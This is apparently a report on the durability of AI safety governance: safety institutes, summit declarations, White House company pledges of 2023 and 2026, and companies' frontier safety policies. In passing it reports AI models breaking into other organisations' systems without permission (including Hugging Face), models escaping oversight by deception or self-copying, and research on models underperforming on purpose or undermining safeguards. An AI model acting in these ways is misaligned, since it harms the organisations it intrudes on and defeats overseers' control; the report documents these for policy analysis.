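Japan and Canada provide milder tests. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 and Canada in November 2024, and in both countries the main governing party has since changed its leader but stayed in office. South Korea's institute opened in late November 2024, days before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The declaration led to his removal from office, and the opposition won the presidency the following June.

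All three countries still belonged to the international network of institutes in 2026, when it met in Seoul under the new South Korean government. The Canadian institute, which still had "Safety" in its name, also published an essay on what evaluators should disclose, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Membership is good evidence that an institute exists but rather poor evidence of what its staff do. South Korea is an imperfect comparison with the United States, because its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, provides for such an institute in law.

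Singapore's institute also kept "Safety" in its name, and Australia was setting up a new AI Safety Institute in May 2026, when it signed a memorandum with Britain on "safety and security" (Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026)). The move away from "safety" in institute names therefore looks more like an American and British development than a general one.

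### The network of institutes

The network began as a statement of intent, which the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree first international network of AI safety institutes*. Officials launched the network in San Francisco that November, two weeks after Trump won the US election. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, which was the first chair. Germany and Italy had signed the statement in Seoul but did not join.

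In their mission statement, the founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to research risks, develop common testing practices and shared ways of interpreting test results, and help countries with less expertise. They also meant to "suggest solutions" that would reduce the harm from advanced AI.

Thirteen months later, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's headline was *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The official explanation for the change was long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and ministers now talked mainly about public trust as a condition for adopting AI (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement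 and evaluations driven forward*). The UK AI Security Institute's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (early 2026) describes the network as having "re-focused" on the science behind evaluation.

No member has publicly blamed the United States for the name change. But by then the American and British bodies had both dropped "safety" from their own names, while several smaller members had not, so the new name suited the two most powerful members better than the rest. The others may also have accepted it to keep the United States in, and all ten were still members in 2026.

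They had also finished their first joint guidance for outside organizations that test AI models. It covers how to choose what to measure, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, and run and record the tests. Without shared methods, two teams can test the same model and disagree only because one gave it more time or better tools. The guidance builds on a NIST document, so the network is still using American technical work under Trump. The network was planning further guidance on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

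The network has arguably produced more since it narrowed its aims. Agreeing on how to measure a danger requires very little of a government, but agreeing on what to do about it could require a great deal, and the second kind of work has faded from the network's stated purpose. Some disagreement also remains about openness. The Canadian essay argues for as much transparency as possible, except for details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards, at a time when the American centre had stopped publishing most of its findings.

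### Four declarations

Governments have issued a joint text at each of the four AI summits since 2023.

| Summit | Who signed | Notable absences | Treatment of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with New Zealand joining later | None among the leading AI powers | Main subject, with a warning of "catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU, then ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China | One of three goals, but with the most detailed account of severe risks |
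| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain | One short paragraph and a few adjectives |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, with later additions | No American, British or Chinese absence | A section on "secure and trusted" AI |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, including tools for safety testing, but they accepted that national approaches might differ, so almost any policy is compatible with the declaration.

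The ministers in Seoul were more specific, naming two kinds of severe risk: a model that helps someone outside government acquire chemical or biological weapons, and a model that escapes human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, "with the ambition" of having proposals ready before the next summit, in France (Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024)).

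The Paris statement contains no thresholds. In its single paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories commend the two earlier summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise further work on information integrity and transparency (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The rest is mostly about access, jobs, energy and the environment. The Seoul promise with the clearest deadline had therefore dropped out of the summit texts within nine months, although most of the governments that made it were still in office.

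The United States and Britain gave different official reasons for refusing to sign the Paris declaration. The Americans had reportedly objected to references to "sustainable and inclusive AI" (LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025)), and Vance told the summit that growth should come before safety. The British government wanted more practical clarity on global governance and closer attention to national security. The Law Gazette concluded that the two had declined "apparently for contrary reasons", the Americans because the text implied too much regulation and the British because it was too weak. Downing Street denied following Trump. Birtwistle found it difficult to identify what Britain disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, while UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because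 it left room to work closely with American partners.

Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration makes its explanation for not signing the earlier one harder to believe. That explanation implies that Labour refused because the text gave too little weight to security. The New Delhi declaration, reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". It refers to "potential security aspects" and recognizes the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", but it neither clarifies global governance nor deals with national security. The United States signed it too. British ministers may have lowered their expectations of summits, but on both occasions Britain made the same choice as the United States.

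Far more governments, including Russia and Iran, signed the New Delhi declaration than signed Bletchley's. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organizations when the declaration was released, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, which must have made signing easier. MeriTalk saw the American signature as a sign of a global shift towards voluntary safety measures, but the earlier declarations were voluntary too and differed mainly in what governments volunteered to do.

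Changes of government explain only part of this decline. Emmanuel Macron was president of France both at the time of Bletchley and when he hosted the Paris summit, and Narendra Modi was prime minister of India throughout. Each host chose themes that suited his country, and each wanted a text that many states could sign. Trump's return probably limited what New Delhi could include, since his administration had just shown it would refuse a declaration it disliked. His return can't explain the Paris summit's focus on action and opportunity, which France had already planned.

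The Bletchley Declaration has survived changes of government, but only in the minimal sense that no state has publicly withdrawn from it. Although Vance told the Paris summit that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, the United States never removed its name from the declaration. Renouncing it would have caused an argument without freeing the administration from any obligation.

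### The Manchester Compact

Burnham now wants a stronger text. In September 2026 he proposed using Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a global agreement on AI, presenting Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He particularly feared AI that improves itself without human direction.

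The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails" for governments to agree on:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

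Prompt reporting and independent checks would be easier to verify than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Control over AI is also the central subject again, after almost disappearing at the Paris and New Delhi summits. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other governments and to companies that agree to independent evaluation. He has also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The compact would therefore start with an established technical body that has the money and staff to look after it, which the summit declarations mostly lacked.

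No other government has to accept the plan, which is for a political agreement. Burnham has not proposed a treaty or penalties. Getting both the United States and China to sign may require vaguer language, which a later government could quietly reinterpret. Even if the G20 adopts the compact on schedule in 2027, the United States will elect a new president in November 2028, and Britain must hold a general election by August 2029.

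## Company pledges to two presidents, in 2023 and 2026

Governments sign the summit declarations, but American presidents have also twice asked for promises directly from the companies that build the models. Joe Biden's White House obtained eight commitments in 2023. Donald Trump obtained a shorter accord in September 2026, and five of the six companies that signed it had also signed the 2023 pledge. The two pledges are unusually easy to compare because mostly the same companies made the same kind of promise to presidents from opposite parties.

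### The eight commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed first, on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits them to:

1. Have staff and outside experts red-team major new models, which means attacking a model to find its faults.
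2. Share information about risks with each other and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report faults.
5. Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognize them.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the company's safety tests.
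7. Research risks to society, including bias, and protect privacy and children.
8. Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the pledges as a "bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

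The commitments stayed the same between the first two rounds, but their scope changed. In July, the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. A company well behind the leaders could have signed that version without committing to much. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

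Both versions state, in the same words, that the companies "intend" the pledge to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". That wording sets no expiry date and doesn't depend on who is president, so by its own terms the pledge continued after Trump's inauguration. Congress has not passed a law that would end it. California has passed a law on frontier AI transparency, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines, but the pledge doesn't specify whether one state's rules would count. Nor does it specify whether the promises would take effect again if a later government repealed the regulations that had replaced them.

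### How well the companies had kept the pledge by the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, which they divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the pledge. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

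The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
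| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for finding faults | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper scores Palantir inconsistently on weight security. The introduction, which gives the 17% figure, lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points, but the detailed scores give the company full marks. The overall average is about 53% either way.

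A company could keep its promise and still score zero. Wang and colleagues gave a point only when a company's own publications showed that it had done what it promised, and they ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliges companies to publish much. A company that guarded its weights carefully but published nothing about how it did so could therefore score zero on weight security. Silence is easiest to excuse there, because a detailed account of the defences might help a thief. Still, each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

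The scores can also be too generous. Half the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, and most of those companies got full scores for marking such content because they had none to mark. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% therefore better measures how much evidence companies had published than how often they kept their pledges.

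Some points depended on the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing information with it, through their 2024 memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies scored for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the institute's consortium. A new administration could therefore have lowered the companies' scores by closing the institute, even if no company had changed its mind.

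The study gives some support to the objection that companies promise what they would have done anyway. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had had at least 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market them, but none scored for helping citizens understand the technology. The study has no scores from before the pledge, so it is not possible to tell from it whether signing changed what any company did.

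It can't show an effect of the new government either, because all its evidence dates from before Trump took office in January 2025. It gives a baseline, but to detect a change, someone would have to apply the same indicators to later evidence and separate the new president's effect from that of fiercer competition.

Wang and colleagues observe that when Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, nobody undid the companies' pledges. This is weaker evidence of durability than it sounds, because Trump had no power to revoke the pledges and the companies had little to gain by renouncing them. There was also no office overseeing the pledges that the new administration could close. Wang and colleagues consider this a design flaw, because nobody was responsible for monitoring what the companies did or telling the public about it.

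### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump met technology executives for lunch at the White House, and he and six of them signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the six executives as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. Of the six companies, only xAI had not signed the 2023 pledge.

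Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
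3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the accord, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but the companies commit to them regardless.

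There is no penalty for breaking the accord. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which would make it a political commitment. He also compared it to a constitution and called it "a form of protection", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). His signature makes the document look more like an agreement than the 2023 pledge did, but all four layers place duties on the companies, not the president.

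Trump expected the companies to enforce the accord themselves. "They're really going to be policing each other," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). To do that, the companies would need to see one another's results, but under the four layers each auditor's findings go to the board of the company it audits. A rival would probably learn of a failure only when something went wrong in public. Trump also named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could go after people who misuse AI. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that make deceptive promises.

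Reactions were mixed. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered the commitment a step towards self-regulation that was positive in many ways but left questions unanswered. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

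The third layer drew separate criticism because, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out, the accord names no auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the deal a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from an accreditation rule.

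Another weakness is that auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company's only control is an alarm that sounds when a model contacts an outside computer more than a thousand times in an hour. If the alarm sounds when it should, the company passes, and the auditor need not consider whether a thousand is a sensible limit.

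### What returned, what vanished and what is new

The table compares the 2023 text with the accord as Mascellino and Free Press Journal describe it. "Absent" in the third column means neither source mentions the subject.

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming of major new models | Monitoring during training and deployment | Returned in another form |
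| Biological, chemical and cyber risks | Named | Named | Returned |
| Self-replication, radiological risks | Named | Absent | Vanished |
| Models hacking into other systems unprompted | Not named | Controls should prevent it | New |
| Outside experts | Help with red-teaming | Assess the company's controls | Returned with a different job |
| Sharing information | With companies and governments, on risks and standards | Regular meetings on standards | Narrowed |
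| Security of model weights | Cybersecurity and insider checks | Absent | Vanished |
| Rewards for finding faults | Bounties, contests or prizes | Absent | Vanished |
| Marking AI-generated content | Watermarks or similar | Absent | Vanished |
| Public reports | For each significant new model | Absent | Vanished |
| Bias, privacy and children | Research and protection | Absent | Vanished |
| Cancer, climate and education | General support | Absent | Vanished |
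| Internal checks | "Empowering" trust and safety teams | A team that tests the controls | Mostly new |
| Board oversight | Absent | Independent committee | New |
| Duration | Until regulation covers the same issues | Possible codification later | No equivalent end point |

Unlike the 2023 text, which mostly lists things for companies to do, the 2026 text mostly lists people who check compliance. This is an improvement in one respect, because the first pledge left each company to judge its own compliance. Wang and colleagues found that companies sometimes gave themselves credit too easily. Salesforce, for example, counted a bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. An auditor with access to internal records could catch such cases, and could also examine how model weights are secured without revealing the details to potential thieves.

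But the results of these checks stay inside the company. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a board committee. A company could satisfy all four layers and publish nothing, and anyone scoring it from outside would have to give it zero. Wang and colleagues could do their study only because companies had published so much, and they recommended that future commitments let the public verify them.

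Politics explains some of the omissions, such as bias, given the Trump administration's hostility to work on it. The omission of weight security is harder to explain politically, because an administration preoccupied with China should want American companies to protect their models from theft. Companies had also published less evidence on this commitment than on any other. The signatories may have thought that other arrangements covered it, or the companies may not have wanted auditors to examine it.

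The 2026 additions follow events quite closely. Mascellino connects the clause on hacking to disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. The 2023 commitments addressed the risk of models copying themselves, but treated hacking mainly as something a person might use a model to do.

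The number of signatories also fell, from sixteen companies to six. The five that signed both pledges averaged about 71% on the 2023 indicators, compared with roughly 45% for the eleven that signed only the first. The second pledge therefore mostly covers companies that had published more evidence of keeping the first. Amazon and Microsoft are exceptions, as they scored 67% and 73% but did not sign the second pledge.

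### Implementation by December 2026

The September accord contained no dates. Trump was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's task force had adopted a charter by mid-October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. It met the signatories on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed.

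| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum standards for those controls, and aim for a first compliance review by a board committee |

These dates were all in the future when the White House announced them, so the only evidence of implementation is a meeting and a timetable. The companies "committed" to having minimum standards, but according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will only "aim" to have their board committees meet. Stan adds that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the target by hiring an auditor on 31 December and receive the first findings a year later.

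Even so, the accord got more follow-up in nine weeks than the first pledge seems to have received in its first year and a half. It has a body that meets the companies and asks about progress. Outsiders will also be able to check whether companies meet some of the deadlines, such as having an external auditor in January 2027, without seeing confidential material.

### A renewed promise or a replacement

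The 2023 pledge had not formally ended when Trump asked for another, but it seems to have had little influence on his administration. Five of the six companies had already promised to let outside experts test their major models. If the White House had considered that promise still in force, it could have asked how they were keeping it. Instead, it drafted a new accord with them. Neither Mascellino nor Scribner and colleagues mentioned the earlier commitments when they reported on the accord, which suggests that people following AI policy no longer thought those commitments applied.

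Under the memoranda on testing, the companies kept supplying models while a successor government renegotiated the terms. The company pledges, by contrast, look more like two separate episodes, twenty months into one presidency and thirty months into another, connected by little except the companies.

The practice of asking companies for pledges is a better example of continuity. Trump had pushed back against calls for new AI safety rules, yet he ended up seeking voluntary pledges, as Biden had. Both presidents faced a technology that worried people, a Congress that had not passed a law, and companies that were willing to sign, but their purposes differed. Biden's White House called its pledge "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Duball describes Trump's accord as a stopgap in place of federal legislation that the president opposes, though Zuckerberg told reporters that it was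 "a start". Voluntary pledges evidently suit governments that want regulation later as well as governments that don't want it at all.

This makes the practice of pledging durable, but not any particular promise. Someone who relied on the 2023 commitment to publish safety reports gains nothing from a 2026 commitment to have a board committee. Like the testing agreements, the accord gives priority to dangers the government already feared, such as models hacking into other people's computers.

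The accord will face a change of president in January 2029. Trump's signature could make it an easy target for a Democratic successor, much as Biden's name made the 2023 order an easy target. Its task force belongs to the administration and could disappear with it. The auditors and board committees, if companies appoint them, would belong to the companies, so a new president could not abolish them by order.

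## The Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety policies

Between the two White House pledges, most of the leading AI companies made a promise that was harder to keep. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set out in advance what would make them stop. Each would publish a frontier safety policy, which describes the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies publish their revisions to these policies, usually with reasons, so readers can tell when a promise was weakened or strengthened.

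### What the companies signed

The signatories named in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with companies from France, China, South Korea and the Gulf. Each company promised to:

1. Publish a safety policy on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.
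2. Set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them, and explain how it chose those thresholds.
3. Keep risks below the thresholds and, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not.

The third promise is only as strict as the thresholds, which each company sets for itself, with government input "as appropriate". Another clause, which covers the paragraph containing the promise to stop, allows the companies' approaches to "evolve in the future" if they publish their reasons. On a literal reading, a company could drop even that promise without breaching the Seoul text, as long as it publicly explained why.

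The companies also affirmed a list of good practices that matches the Biden White House's eight commitments of 2023 almost item by item. Those commitments therefore also appear in a document that two other governments announced, but this hasn't given them much more protection, because both governments lost power within about a year.

### Who published

By the time of the Paris summit, Labour governed Britain, South Korea had an acting president and Donald Trump had been in office for three weeks. Many of the companies still published safety policies. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three policies in August 2024 and counted twelve in March 2025. Ten of the twelve came from the original sixteen signatories, although xAI's was still a draft, and the other two came from Magic and Nvidia. The new British government also continued to maintain the list of signatories,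 and added more to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened.

None of the companies that had missed the deadline caught up between March and December. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that month, lists the same twelve companies. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four original signatories had published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices.

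This pattern suggests that the deadline had an effect. If companies had been publishing only when it suited them, some of the stragglers would probably have published later in 2025. The pattern also suggests that Trump's return did not deter companies from publishing. Elon Musk was working for the new administration in February 2025, and his company xAI still produced its draft. But publishing a document takes little effort, and what the companies commit to do in it matters more.

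### What reviewers found in the texts

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the twelve policies low scores, with a median of about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The reviewers found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

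The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that only Meta defined its thresholds by outcomes, meaning the harm a model could cause. But the institute also found that Meta set the trigger for action too high and left unclear who would decide. xAI had numerical thresholds but did not specify what would happen if a model crossed one. By the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five leading companies had published fuller policies. The institute still thought these had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

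Vague policies also rarely need amending, because almost anything a company does will fit them. OpenAI and Anthropic had fairly specific policies and have revised them conspicuously, but this doesn't show that their conduct has slipped further than that of companies with vaguer policies.

### OpenAI: a clause about rivals, then a pause

OpenAI published the first version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Fortune (2025) summarizes the original release rule as a promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The rule applied to the risk left after safeguards, so it was less strict than that summary suggests.

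OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) replaced it with two thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. A model has "Critical" capability if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have such safeguards during development as well.

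Under the same revision, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its stated reason was the need to respond to "shifts in the frontier landscape". OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards "more protective". These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

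OpenAI also removed persuasion, such as the use of its models to sway voters, from the policy, because it now wanted to cover only risks that met five criteria, including being measurable, severe, and either instantaneous or irreversible. It would handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. OpenAI tightened the policy in other ways, promising separate reports on how well its safeguards work and starting to study whether models might deliberately underperform in tests or undermine safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, found the new version clearer and better on the risks of misaligned models inside the company. But the reviewer didn't consider it "much of a commitment", since it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

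The Critical threshold first mattered in August 2026. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached that level in hacking. OpenAI was also dealing with an incident in which its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company disclosed that it had:

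- paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release
- kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold
- expanded its monitoring, at a cost of roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity being monitored.

On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it rated Astra as its first Critical model and set out stronger safeguards for the release.

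This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary policy can change a company's behaviour even when the change is expensive. OpenAI had promised safeguards during development for models at this level, and it slowed development when a model approached that level. The break-in alone might have been enough to make it do so, though. OpenAI also concluded that it needed to go "beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise the policy again, this time apparently to add protections.

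### Anthropic: the end of the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out "AI Safety Levels", groups of safeguards that the company must have in place before its models become more dangerous. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the next three versions kept this commitment. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

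Anthropic was already loosening some details of its policy. In October 2024, three weeks before the American election, it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that short intervals had led to rushed tests, and admitted to several small breaches of the policy's first version, including a round of tests that finished three days late. The same update added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third safety level, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on such thefts.

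On 24 February 2026, Anthropic made a major change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separating what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the stricter safeguards are now only recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all the competitors near the frontier can make a strong case that their own models are safe and Anthropic can't yet match them. This promise doesn't cover the situation where a careless rival is close behind, which is when a company would be most tempted to neglect safety.

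Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** The company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Slower laboratory trials finished after more powerful models had come out.
- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. Instead it faced an "anti-regulatory political climate".
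- **Safeguards no company could manage alone.** Anthropic cited a RAND report which concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

Anthropic put the matter more bluntly to Business Insider, as Firstpost relays, citing "heightened competition" as well as a lack of regulation.

The rewrite also tightened some requirements. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in certain cases. If the company cites the risks rivals already pose to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the report. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

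Other changes in 2026 are harder to classify. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists amendments to the threshold for automated AI research. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in what AI can do, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were only keeping progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. Both clarifications rule out readings under which a model would probably cross the threshold sooner. Crossing it can trigger outside review and some of the promises to delay. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been difficult to define.

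In the July text, Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations where it has made no promise to do so. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Chief executive Dario Amodei called this a proactive decision, not a response to an incident. The delay could last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

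Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, then paused nine months later, doing more than its new policy required. But the company chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress. Its critics had wanted a promise that did not depend on the company's judgement at the time.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its first policy in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and revised it in February and September 2025. In the February version, the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause about rivals came two months later. In September, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own policy, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.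 It attributed the update to lessons from earlier versions and expert advice. The two companies moved in opposite directions under the same president and in much the same market, so politics and competition cannot easily explain the difference.

Meta published its policy just before the Paris summit, and xAI replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, all five companies issued updates as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

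Some companies were slower to report on particular models than to publish policies. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its first safety documentation about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety documentation in August. All three cases came after Trump's inauguration, but companies had missed safety promises before then too. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 on four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. Three had yet to give the British institute that access.

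### Which causes fit the dates

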